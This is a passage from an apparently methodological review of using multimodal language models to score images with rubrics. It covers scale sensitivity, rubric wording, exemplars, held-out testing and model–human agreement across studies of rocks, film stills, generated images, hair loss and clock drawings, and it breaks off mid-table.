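It seems natural that 4 out of 5 and 8 out of 10 should mean the same thing. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this on text by giving GPT-5-mini the same 2,284 answers and the same instructions with thirteen different scales. They converted every score to its position on the scale:

position = 100 × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

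They then compared each position with the one from the 0–5 scale. Across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of the scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. Neighbouring scores on a 0–5 scale are 20 points apart, so rounding a finer score to the nearest whole number moves it by at most 10 points, and rounding alone can't explain the larger shifts.

| Scale | Scores more than 10 points from the 0–5 result | Average position on 500 difficult open-ended requests |
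|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | – | 97.4 |
| 0 to 10 | 10% | 93.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 11% | 93.3 |
| −5 to 5 | 11% | 97.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 16% | 94.9 |
| 3 to 15 | 16% | 94.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19% | 88.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24% | 89.9 |

Some of the 10% for the 0–10 scale may be ordinary variation between runs. The odd ranges clearly did worse, mainly because the model tended to give round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. This probably represented a near-top score, but 7.0 is only 80% of the way up that scale. A range from 1.3 to 2.04 caused much less trouble, because 2.0 is almost at the top.

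Changing the prompt could partly correct this. When the researchers added an instruction to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer, the share of large shifts fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of mathematics problems scored from 6.2 to 7.2. On open-ended requests, where excellence is a matter of opinion, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Listing the permitted scores generally helped less.

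Averaged over the scales, 19.9% of scores shifted by more than 10 points on open-ended tasks that require judgment, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Judging an attribute such as "wealthy" resembles the open-ended tasks, although the study used no images or detailed rubrics. Sensitivity also varied between models. On questions with known answers, changing the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 shifted scores by more than 10 points in 5% of cases for Qwen3.7-Plus and 99% for Llama 3.1 8B. Translating the instructions into Korean usually made GPT-5-mini more sensitive, so a translated rubric needs its own test.

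These results don't show which scale is most accurate, because the reference was another of the model's own scales, not human scores. A rubric can describe every score on a short scale, but rounding is coarser. If scores are spread evenly, rounding to whole numbers adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.29 steps, which is 5.8 points out of 100 on a 0–5 scale and 2.9 on a 0–10 scale. Probability-weighted scores avoid most of this error.

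### Telling the model how to use the scale

If a model crowds its scores into one part of the scale, researchers can tell it to spread them out. Sanders and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, which had rated the visual similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9 and given lower ratings than people did. In a second prompt, they told it to use the full range, choose 4 or 5 when unsure, and reserve 1 and 2 for rocks that differ in every meaningful way. They also told it that most ratings should fall in the middle.

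The new prompt spread the ratings over more of the scale, but their distribution still differed from the human one. The order of the pairs hardly changed, and the old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.923. The maps of the rocks built from each set were nearly identical. Their average correlation with the dimensions people use to tell rocks apart was 0.750 with the new prompt and 0.746 with the old one. The new prompt therefore changed the level and spread of the scores but added almost no information about the rocks.

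That may still be useful to someone who needs scores on the human scale. But an instruction about how often to use each score can also introduce an error. A labeller told to rate most streets as average may pull a rich city and a poor city towards the same middle score, shrinking the difference the researcher wants to measure. Describing what each score looks like avoids this, because the description applies to one image at a time. Even with descriptions, though, models may not use the full scale. Zhang and colleagues described all six scores for clock drawings, and the models still avoided both ends.

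### Exemplars, unusable images and output format

Exemplars show the labeller what a score looks like. In the essay study, Huynh and colleagues added a good, a middling and a poor graded essay to the separate requests, along with some background on the assignment. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose significantly on all 13 criteria. Llama's rose on two, fell on three and didn't change clearly on the other eight.

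Explanations may matter more than the number of exemplars. Two of the assignments came with many graded essays and reasons for each grade. Cutting the essays to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.44 to 0.39 on one assignment and from 0.695 to 0.687 on the other. The third assignment's essays had no explanations, and cutting them to three raised tau from 0.63 to 0.64. For images, a researcher might therefore add a sentence to each exemplar explaining its score.

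A "cannot judge" option keeps unusable images from receiving ordinary scores. Suppose the streets in a district deserve a 7, but a wall or a lorry hides the street in a tenth of the photographs. If the labeller gives those photographs a 5, the district's average falls to 6.8. This 0.2-point error is as large as the effect of redevelopment on wealth scores in Tan's study. However, a labeller may also use the option for streets that are visible but difficult to score, which leaves a sample that is easier than the full set.

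A provider's safety filter can remove images too. In the study by Nowicki and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88 of 1,676 pictures and GPT-4.1 blocked 34, all from a collection that includes nudity. Newer models blocked none. The researchers suspect that the blocked pictures were more intense than the others, which would bias averages over the remaining pictures. A labelling program should record these refusals separately from "cannot judge" answers.

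The output format can determine whether the model writes its reason before or after the score. OpenAI's guide has the model return a verdict and a reason in a fixed JSON structure that lists the verdict first. If the model writes them in that order, the reason cannot influence the verdict. Putting the evidence first lets it influence the score, but also adds the variation in reasoning described earlier. Finding out which order gives better labels requires testing both on rated images.

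### A weak rubric rewritten

The one-line rubric could become:

> Rate how wealthy the street in this photograph would look to an adult living in the same city. Judge only its appearance, and do not estimate incomes or house prices. Consider the materials and upkeep of buildings, pavements, planting and street furniture, how clean the street is, and any other visible signs of wealth or poverty. Ignore weather, season, time of day and picture quality. Describe the evidence in one sentence, then give a whole number from 0 to 5. A score of 0 means most buildings and pavements are in serious disrepair, 1 means neglect is common, with some serious disrepair, 2 means ordinary materials with some neglect, 3 means ordinary materials in good repair, 4 means good materials and careful upkeep along most of the street, and 5 means expensive materials and excellent upkeep throughout. Give a 5 to every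 street that fits that description. If too little of the street is visible, answer "cannot judge" and explain why.

Each change has a purpose that a researcher can check:

| Change | What it should fix | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance to local adults, not income | Scores that mix two attributes | Include shabby streets with high incomes and tidy ones with low incomes, and check that the scores follow residents' ratings of appearance |
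| Named cues, with others allowed | Scores based on features that people ignore | Remove one cue at a time and see whether agreement with people falls |
| Ignore weather, season and picture quality | Lower scores for fog or bare trees | Score photographs of the same unchanged street from different visits |
| 0 to 5, with every score described | Different meanings of the same number | Compare the average and spread with human scores, and repeat with a 0–10 scale |
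| A rule for giving a 5 | A top score that the labeller never uses | Count the 5s among the streets that people rated highest |
| "Cannot judge" | Ordinary scores for unusable photographs | Add photographs of walls and tunnels, and count wrong answers in both directions |
| Evidence before the score | A reason that cannot affect the score | Reverse the order and compare agreement with people |

Some of these changes may have little effect. In Tan's experiment, telling the model to ignore weather only slightly reduced false reports of change. Naming local adults may not change the scores at all, but it makes clear whose ratings to collect for comparison.

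To test how each part of a rubric affects the scores, a researcher can score the same 200 photographs with the full rubric and with versions that each lack one part. Comparing the versions image by image detects much smaller differences than comparing their averages. The researcher should also run the full rubric a second time, perhaps with its cues reordered, to see how much the scores change when nothing important has changed.

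### When more detail makes the labels worse

Some evidence supports the common belief that a more detailed rubric is better. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), models graded long research reports, and adding brief examples to each criterion raised their agreement with people by 3–4% on a two-way scale and 2–3% on a three-way scale. In the essay study, GPT-4o also improved with the extra material.

But in the same experiment on research reports, agreement fell by 15–20% when the researchers had a language model rewrite the experts' short criteria with more qualifiers and examples. One possible reason is that each added qualifier changes what the criterion requires. Detail can clarify a rubric when the writer knows what the human raters meant, but plausible detail from elsewhere can change the rubric's meaning. The longer privacy instructions tested by Baia and colleagues also changed the question,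 and they made LLaVA miss many private photographs.

Adding detail to a rubric can make scores more repeatable but less valid. Suppose people's impression of a street's wealth is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance: upkeep, which is easy to describe, and architectural character, which is not. A model that perfectly follows a rubric covering only upkeep will give each image the same score every time, but its scores will have a correlation of only √(1/2), or about 0.71, with people's full impression.

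An open question such as "how wealthy does this street look?" might cover both parts of the impression but add random error with the same variance as one part. Two runs would then correlate at only 2/3 (0.67), but a single run would correlate with the full impression at √(2/3) (0.82), and the average of four runs with independent errors would reach 0.94. A researcher who chose the rubric with the more repeatable scores would therefore choose the one that correlates less with the full impression.

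The rewritten rubric therefore allows other visible signs of wealth. Scoring the open question alongside the detailed one may also help. If human ratings agree more closely with the open question's scores, the cues in the detailed question probably leave something out.

### Tuning the wording on human scores

Researchers often adjust a rubric until its scores match a sample of human ratings. Some of the improvement will be luck. Suppose 20 wordings all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a researcher tests each on 100 rated pairs of photographs. The standard deviation of each measured accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. If errors are independent between wordings, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average, even though its true accuracy is still 60%. Similar wordings make similar errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of wordings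 tested.

Keeping some rated images out of the tuning allows a fairer test of accuracy. *UrbanAlign* used 60% of its comparisons to fit the weights, 20% to choose cues and settings, and 20% for the final test. The researchers tried 50,000 combinations of settings on the second part, so the accuracy of the best combination there would have been a very optimistic estimate. They reported results from the third part.

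A held-out test set protects against this only if it is separate from the tuning set. Two photographs of one street taken a year apart should go in the same set, because a wording that happens to suit the first will probably suit the second. The researcher should also use the test set only once, because changing the wording after seeing the result and then testing again is tuning on the test set.

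Checking whether a rubric's wording has been fitted to its raters' tastes requires ratings from new people, because new images rated by the same people would reflect the same tastes. Mushkani's twelve Montreal residents, for example, might dislike a style of building that other residents admire, and a rubric tuned to their ratings would apply that preference to every street. A tuned rubric also needs retesting when the model changes, because the edits that helped GPT-4o on the essays did not reliably help Llama.

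A held-out set of 100 images is large enough to detect a rubric that worked only on the tuning sample, but too small to choose between two similar wordings. A measured correlation of 0.70 on 100 images is compatible with a true value from about 0.58 to 0.79, while the wording changes in the *SCRIBE* experiment changed the correlation by at most 0.015. When the difference is that small, the shorter version is usually better because it costs less to run and has less for the researcher to check.

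## How closely models agree with people, attribute by attribute

Even with a well-tested rubric, a model labels some attributes better than others. When GPT-4o rated 360 rock photographs, its scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.89 for lightness, but only 0.61 for how organised the texture looked. The images, raters and model were the same for both attributes, so the difference comes from the attribute.

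Agreement figures are safest to compare within a single study, because percentages, kappas and correlations use different scales and studies differ in how many people rated each image. Most of the studies below tested GPT-4o or other models from 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced. Current models may well agree with people more closely, though the ranking of attributes by agreement may have changed less.

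### Attributes with a checkable answer

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make image generators produce a more varied mix of people. Measuring the mix requires a label for every picture, so the paper also tests whether GPT-4o can supply the labels. Two annotators labelled 600 generated pictures, 200 each for gender, race (five categories) and eyeglasses. GPT-4o was given the same choices, including "uncertain".

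On gender and eyeglasses, GPT-4o matched each annotator on 98–100% of the pictures, and the annotators matched each other on 99–100%. CLIP, an older and smaller image classifier, did nearly as well as GPT-4o on gender, but on eyeglasses it matched the annotators on only 68–69% of the pictures from one generator and 88% of those from another.

The results for race are odd. On pictures generated by SDXL, GPT-4o agreed with the first annotator 95.1% of the time and with the second 82.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other only 78.7% of the time. If all three labelled the same pictures, then in the 21.3% of cases where the annotators differed, GPT-4o usually matched the first annotator (about 16–17% of all pictures) rather than the second (about 4%), and it almost never gave a different label where the annotators agreed.

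The figures for the other generator, SANA, cannot all come from the same set of pictures. GPT-4o differed from the first annotator on 4.7% of pictures and from the second on 14.1%. If the set were the same, the annotators could have differed from each other on at most 18.8%, but the reported figure is 20.0%. Perhaps each comparison left out the pictures that either of its two raters had marked "uncertain", which would make the sets slightly different.

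The 95% is therefore not an accuracy rate, because the people in these pictures don't exist and the only standard for whether a face is white or Latino is how people classify it. A user who had hired only the first annotator would conclude that GPT-4o is nearly perfect, while one who had hired only the second would count about one label in six as wrong. More annotators would show which of the two is closer to how people usually classify these faces. Such figures can also leave out hard cases. When Gaintseva and colleagues later used GPT-4o as the standard on about 1,600 pictures per generator, they dropped those it marked "uncertain", which for race was about a fifth of the pictures.

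Models can struggle with an attribute even when it has a definite answer. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, rendered three-dimensional human bodies, half of them with joints bent in impossible ways, and asked five models whether each body was anatomically correct. A person answered correctly 78.2% of the time. GPT-4o scored 51.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, and the other three between 47.7% and 51.2%, so none did meaningfully better than chance.

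The same models did better at checking whether one household object was in the stated direction from another. GPT-4o was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 99% for a person. When judging whether a picture matched a named style, such as anime or realism, GPT-4o scored 61.8% and a person scored 79%.

When judging anatomy, the models tended to mistake energetic poses, such as a person kicking a football, for impossible ones. The researchers asked three of the models to write down the joint angles before answering. The angles were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%. The models therefore seem to be worse at deciding which angles a body can reach than at estimating the angles.

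### Perceptual attributes

The study of rocks by Dickson and colleagues allows the cleanest comparison between attributes, because the same twenty people rated ten attributes of the same images on a scale from 1 to 9. The images are photographs of igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary rocks, 120 of each. Seven of the attributes, including lightness, grain and shininess, came from an earlier analysis of which rocks people find similar. The other three help to classify rocks: conchoidal fracture (smooth, curved breaks like those in glass), pegmatitic structure (very large crystals) and porphyritic texture (fragments set in fine-grained rock).

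The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the three Claude 3 models at temperature zero, with a separate request for each rock and attribute. The wording was almost identical to the instructions for the human raters. In a second run, each request also included three exemplars that the human raters had also used, showing a low, a medium and a high value.

GPT-4o did best overall. In the table, "one person" is the average correlation between one rater and the mean of the other nineteen, and "groups of ten" is the correlation between the means of two random halves of the raters. The last column is a Spearman–Brown estimate of how many people's ratings would have to be averaged to follow the shared human impression as closely as GPT-4o's rating does without exemplars.

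| Attribute | One person | Groups of ten | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with exemplars | GPT-4o's rating is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.3 people |
| Fine or coarse grain | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| Shininess | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| Strength of colour | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Porphyritic texture | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
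| Red or green hue | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| Conchoidal fracture | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| Pegmatitic structure | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| Smoothness | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| Organised texture | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.8 |

GPT-4o predicted the average rating better than one person did on seven of the ten attributes, but it did not match a group of ten people on any of them. Its correlations were similar for hue (0.84) and conchoidal fracture (0.82). However, people agree so closely about hue that one person does slightly better than GPT-4o, while it would take about four people to match it on fracture.

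Exemplars barely helped GPT-4o. Its correlation for smoothness rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and no other attribute changed by more than 0.02. Exemplars helped Claude 3 Sonnet, a weaker model, much more, raising its correlation from 0.32 to 0.68 for smoothness and from 0.38 to 0.66 for pegmatitic structure. Weighting GPT-4o's possible answers by their probabilities produced the small gains described earlier. With both exemplars and weighting, GPT-4o's correlation for smoothness reached 0.80, above the figure for one person.

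The researchers also averaged the ratings of GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Compared with GPT-4o alone, this raised the correlation for lightness to 0.93 and for hue to 0.90, but lowered it for shininess from 0.88 to 0.83. Adding weaker models helps only where their errors differ enough from GPT-4o's to cancel out.

All these models are now old, but the photographs and human ratings are public, so anyone can repeat the test with a current model. A good result would call for some caution, because the model may have been trained on the ratings.

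### Social and aesthetic judgments

Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, studied 136 social features, such as whether someone is lonely or compliant, in 468 stills, mostly from Hollywood films. Judging these features takes inference from posture, expression and setting. Ten people rated each feature in each still with a slider from "not at all" to "very much". Despite the title, the main results come from GPT-4.1, which rated all the features in one request. The researchers averaged its ratings over five runs.

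The correlation between the model's ratings and the average human ratings was 0.79 when all features and stills were pooled. Pooling inflates the correlation because some features are common in films and others are rare, so ratings that reflected only how common each feature is would still correlate with people's ratings. When calculated separately for each feature, the correlation averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.41 for "compliant" to 0.95 for lying down.

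One person's ratings correlated with the mean of the others at 0.59 on average, and GPT-4.1 did better than that on 130 of the 136 features. GPT-4.1's correlation with the mean of ten people was 0.74. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of about three people would do equally well, and the mean of five would reach about 0.80. The study also found a correlation of 0.75 between two groups of five people, but this isn't directly comparable with the model's 0.74, because a mean of five people is a noisier target than a mean of ten.

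The study also covered 234 short film clips. GPT-4.1 could not take video, so it received eight frames and a transcript of the speech. Its average correlation was again 0.74, but people agreed with each other more than they had on stills, with correlations of 0.66 for one person and 0.81 for groups of five. The model did worst on "ignoring someone", at 0.27. It also did much worse than a single person on yelling, whispering, talking and hitting. A transcript does not record loudness, and eight frames can miss a blow, so the model probably lacked the evidence for these features.

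Seven models described the Montreal street scenes on 30 attributes, and they also did better on visible features than on judgments. Mushkani used accuracy to score attributes that allowed only one answer. For attributes that allowed several, he used the Jaccard index, which is the number of answers that the residents and the model shared, divided by the number that at least one of them gave. If the residents chose trees and benches and the model chose only trees, the index is one half. The models' average scores across all the attributes ranged from 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.31 for Claude Sonnet.

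The layout of the space, the presence of people, vegetation, buildings and the size of the space had the highest scores, averaging between 0.39 and 0.47 across the models. Sustainability, public amenities and cultural elements scored near zero. These categories are either rare in the images or hard to recognise from one picture. Most models scored higher on visible attributes as a group than on judgments, although Qwen2.5-VL scored slightly lower.

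Some of the low scores reflect the human answers used for comparison. Some scenes had only one rater, so the "majority" answer was one person's opinion. The answer options also differed in meaning between models and residents. Mushkani notes that the models were prompted to answer "not applicable" when unsure, while the residents had a separate "cannot judge" option. Several models chose "not applicable" for the overall impression more often than the residents did, and "accessible" less often.

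The models tended to do better on attributes the residents agreed about, but there were exceptions. The residents agreed well about economic activities, but the models scored only moderately, so the pictures probably contain evidence that the models missed or the prompt failed to cover. The residents agreed poorly about the size of the space, but the models scored well on it. One possible reason is that size had only three real answers (small, medium and large), and accuracy is not corrected for matches that occur by chance.

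Models can do as well as individual people on abstract attributes. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) uses the party game *Dixit*, in which a player gives a clue to a surreal picture that some, but not all, of the other players should be able to identify. Five of the researchers rated 150 clues from 1 to 3 on how precisely the clue picks out one picture, how much cultural knowledge it requires, how literal it is and how figurative it is. Two small Gemini models received the same rubric, clues and sets of five pictures.

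| Attribute of the clue | One person with the other four | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with all five | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Cultural knowledge | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Literalness | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Figurativeness | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The models matched the group about as well as one of its members did, though they had a small advantage because the mean of five people is less noisy than the mean of four. The models were also rating a clue about a picture, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well they would rate the picture itself. Kommers and colleagues report alphas of 0.86 to 0.93 for the five people. These are too high to describe single raters, whose correlations with the rest of the group are as low as 0.58, and look more like the reliability of the five-person mean. Treating them as the ceiling for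 a single rater would make the models seem much worse than people.

### Generated images

Developers often want one overall score for a generated image, but a good overall score can hide disagreement about individual attributes. Parthasarathy and colleagues collected pairs of pictures from 14 image generators. More than 40 AI researchers compared the pictures in each pair on a five-point scale, overall and on six attributes. GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with theirs. Among the attributes, the correlation was highest for whether the requested objects were present (0.50) and lowest for style (0.34).

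Only one person rated each pair, so the main data can't be used to measure directly how well people agree with each other. On a subset, the researchers compared these ratings with those of college students and found correlations between 0.75 and 0.88 depending on the attribute, far above GPT-4o's. PickScore, a small model trained on people's choices between images, reached 0.50 overall, slightly better than GPT-4o.

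People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, and beauty had one of the strongest correlations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings did correlate strongly with the presence of the objects. People's ratings of the separate attributes were often related to one another, while GPT-4o's were almost unrelated. People's ratings may have been related partly because one person gave all seven ratings for a pair, so liking one picture overall could have raised all of that picture's ratings.

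A labeller can weight attributes differently from people and still correlate highly with their overall ratings. Suppose beauty and accuracy vary independently, and by the same amount, across a set of images. People's overall rating is 0.8 times beauty plus 0.6 times accuracy, and the labeller's is 0.6 times beauty plus 0.8 times accuracy. These ratings correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.96. But if one picture is one point more beautiful and another is one point more accurate, people prefer the first and the labeller prefers the second. A developer who trained an image generator to maximise this labeller's ratings would get images that are less beautiful than people want.

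Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026), in *Modality Maturity Index*, tested whether a Gemini model could judge if a generated image correctly answered a user's request. The model applied a rubric that people had written for each request, while human annotators judged the images without seeing the rubric. The model and the annotators agreed on 66.5% of 415 images. Scott's π, a close relative of Cohen's kappa, was only 0.28, because chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53.5% of the images.

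Some of the disagreement comes from the set-up. The annotators judged whether the answer worked, while the labeller used a rubric of particular requirements, and its verdict counted as "correct" only if the image met all of them. In a small sample of disagreements across images, text, audio and video, Patel and colleagues found plain errors by the labeller, but also rubrics that rejected acceptable answers. Most of the cases where the labeller was too generous were edits to an existing picture or video that strayed too far from the original, although the labeller had received the original.

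### Expert judgments

Experts can agree closely when they estimate a quantity. Dermatologists measure hair loss with the SALT score, which combines the percentage of hair lost in four views of the scalp:

SALT = 0.18 × left + 0.18 × right + 0.40 × top + 0.24 × back

A patient who has lost half the hair on top and none elsewhere scores 20. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Gupta, Salmasian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o photographs of patients at a children's hospital, taken from the four views. GPT-4o estimated the percentage of hair lost in each view, and the researchers calculated the total scores.

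For 23 sets of photographs, the ICC between GPT-4o and clinicians who scored the same photographs was 0.83, compared with 0.95 between two clinicians. For another 77 sets, the ICC between GPT-4o and clinicians who had scored the patients in person was 0.82. The Pearson correlations were higher, at 0.92 and 0.90, partly because they ignore consistent differences in scoring. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o's scores were on average 15 points above the photograph-based scores and 9 points above the in-person ones. These differences could matter to a patient, because insurers require a minimum score before they pay for some treatments.

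The human figure of 0.95 may be slightly too high. The researchers removed two sets of photographs on which the clinicians differed hugely, for example 0 against 100, and attributed the gaps to data entry errors, which is plausible. The figure is also imprecise because only 23 sets remained. The two clinicians worked in the same hair clinic, so clinicians from different hospitals might agree less.

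GPT-4o also misidentified the view in 31% of the photographs, recognising only 13 of the 100 left views. The researchers used the correct view when calculating the totals. Confusing left with right would not have changed the totals, because the formula gives both sides the same weight. In a rubric that scored the two sides separately, the same error would have put the hair loss on the wrong side.

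Expertise alone does not make people agree. The hair-loss clinicians were estimating an area, which they could in principle measure, while the two design experts who barely agreed about the creativity of milk-frother sketches had nothing measurable to estimate. An ICC of 0.83 would look excellent for creativity, but for hair loss it is lower than the ICC a second clinician achieved.

The table gathers the main figures. Its rows use different measures, so each result is comparable only with the human figure next to it.

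| Attribute and images | Study | Model | Model with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 200 generated pictures | Gaintseva and colleagues | GPT-4o | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Race, 200 generated pictures | Gaintseva and colleagues | GPT-4o | 95% with one annotator, 83–86% with the other | 79–80% |
| Possible or impossible body | Parthasarathy and colleagues | GPT-4o | 52% correct | 78% correct (one person) |
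| Lightness, 360 rocks | Dickson and colleagues | GPT-4o | r = 0.89 | 0.87 (one person), 0.97 (groups of ten) |
| Organised texture, 360 rocks | Dickson and colleagues | GPT-4o | r = 0.61 | 0.66 (one person), 0.89 (groups of ten) |
| 136 social features, film stills | Santavirta and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | r = 0.74 on average | 0.59 (one person), 0.75 (groups of five) |
| Four attributes of 150 clues | Kommers and colleagues | Two Gemini Flash-Lite models | r = 0.60–0.79 | 0.58–0.80 (one person) |
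| Overall preference, generated pairs | Parthasarathy and colleagues | GPT-4o | r = 0.46 | 0.75–0.88, depending on attribute (subset) |
| Correct answer to a request, 415 generated images | Patel and colleagues | A Gemini model | 66.5%, π = 0.28 | – |
| Hair loss, 23 sets of photographs | Gupta and colleagues | GPT-4o | ICC = 0.83 | ICC = 0.95 |

### Why agreement falls for abstract attributes

Agreement is usually lower for abstract attributes than for visible ones. This may be because people disagree with each other, the definition is vague, or the model misses the evidence in the picture, and each cause needs a different remedy.

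Because people disagree, even a perfect labeller's correlation with the average human rating would be only the square root of that average's reliability. For the organised texture of rocks, the mean of twenty people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.94, so a perfect labeller would reach 0.97. GPT-4o reached 0.61. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raises this only to 0.63, while the correlation for lightness rises from 0.89 to 0.90. Human disagreement therefore explains almost none of the gap between the two attributes.

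Noise in the human ratings matters much more when few people rate each image. If only one person had rated the texture of each rock, the reliability would be about 0.45, and a perfect labeller would reach a correlation of only 0.67. This could partly explain the near-zero scores for some Montreal attributes, since no scene had more than three raters. It is a weaker explanation for the generated images, where the students' and researchers' ratings correlated at 0.75 or more. That would allow a perfect labeller to reach about 0.87, but GPT-4o's overall correlation was 0.46.

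Vague definitions are the easiest cause of disagreement to test, because a researcher can rewrite them. Dickson and colleagues noticed that people judged the organisation of the whole rock, while GPT-4 seemed to give high ratings when small parts of it were well organised. They tried a longer prompt that stressed the whole rock and, separately, nine exemplars instead of three. Neither improved the ratings, so explaining what people meant was not enough, at least for this attribute and these models.

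A definition can also be clear but differ from the one people have in mind. This probably accounts for some of the disagreement in the study by Patel and colleagues, where the labeller had a rubric and the annotators didn't. In the *Dixit* study, people and models used the same rubric, and the models did as well as a single person even on figurativeness. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the better agreement to the shared rubric alone, but they suggest that agreement on abstract attributes depends partly on whether people and models use the same definition.

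When people agree with each other and a clear definition doesn't help the model, the most likely explanation is weak vision. The model may fail to recognise a feature, as with the rock textures, or misjudge what it implies, as with the impossible bodies. Sometimes the model's input lacks the evidence, as with the whispering in the film clips, so a better model would not help.

"Abstract" is a loose category, and an attribute's name is a poor guide to how well a model will label it, so researchers have to measure agreement for each attribute. Dickson and colleagues suggest that lightness and colour are easier because people and models are exposed to them everywhere, while a pegmatitic structure has few counterparts outside geology. But conchoidal fracture is just as specialised, and GPT-4o's ratings of it were worth more than four people's. Smoothness is an everyday property, yet GPT-4o did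 worse on it than a single person. One possible reason is that curved, glassy breaks look distinctive, while smoothness in a photograph depends on lighting and scale.

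## Errors that run in one direction

A labeller's scores can be close to people's and still be consistently too high or too low. GPT-5's scores for drawings of clocks were within one point of the human score 92% of the time, but it gave the top score to only 22% of the drawings that people gave the top score. Measures such as agreement within one point don't reveal this kind of error because they don't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low.

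### Three patterns of error

A labeller squeezes its scores toward the middle when it scores poor images too high and good images too low. Psychologists call this central tendency. A lenient labeller scores everything too high, and a severe one scores everything too low. A labeller makes group-dependent errors when its gap from the human score depends on who or what is in the picture. The earlier formula for a score covers all of these once it includes a slope, with m for the average human score:

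average labeller score = m + shift + slope × (human score − m) + group error

A slope below 1 means squeezing. A positive shift means leniency and a negative one severity.

| Human score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller with a slope of 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Labeller lenient by one point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Labeller one point too low on winter photographs (winter scores shown) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

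If the six scores are equally common, the squeezing labeller has the same average as people, 2.5. The lenient labeller cannot give a 6, so images that deserve a 4 get the same score as images that deserve a 5. If half the photographs show winter, the third labeller averages 2.1, which could be mistaken for mild severity toward every image.

### The clock drawings

Zhang and colleagues did the fullest study of squeezing on images. They used drawings from a long-running US health survey of people aged 65 and over, who had to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. The researchers picked 100 drawings for each human score from 1 to 5 and used all 97 that scored 0 in the part of the survey reserved for testing.

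GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored every drawing without explaining their answers. The rubric described each score in a short phrase, such as "reasonably accurate" for a 4 and "accurate depiction of the clock task" for a 5. For comparison, the researchers trained several image classifiers on human-scored drawings by other participants. The best was a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate.

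The study reports a temperature of zero for all four models, which is doubtful for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* states that GPT-5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature. The researchers' software may have dropped the setting, or they may have used the chat version of GPT-5, which did accept a temperature setting. If GPT-5 ran at the default temperature of 1, its scores contain some extra random variation. That probably doesn't explain the squeezing, because Gemini and Claude squeezed their scores more, and OpenAI's rule doesn't affect them.

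A score of 3 or below counts as a sign of cognitive impairment in this study, so the last two columns show how well each model would work as a screening test.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Human score 0–3, model also 0–3 | Human score 4–5, model also 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
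| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

GPT-5 matched the vision transformer on agreement within one point because so many of its errors were exactly one point. Of the drawings that people had scored 0, it scored 35% as 0 and most of the rest as 1. Of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, it scored 22 as 5 and 60 as 4. Gemini scored only three of those 100 as 5.

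By Zhang and colleagues' own cut-off, scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 leaves the screening result unchanged, although they stress that errors at the ends of the scale matter most for screening. The errors in the last column are more serious. Gemini scored 72% of the good drawings at 3 or below, which would raise a false alarm about most healthy people. This looks more like harsh scoring of good drawings than underuse of the top score.

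The researchers tried two other prompts on GPT-5. One added 30 examples, five for each score. The other introduced the model as an expert in image quality and removed the medical language, in case terms such as "cognitive screening" made it cautious.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Correct on human 0s | Correct on human 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
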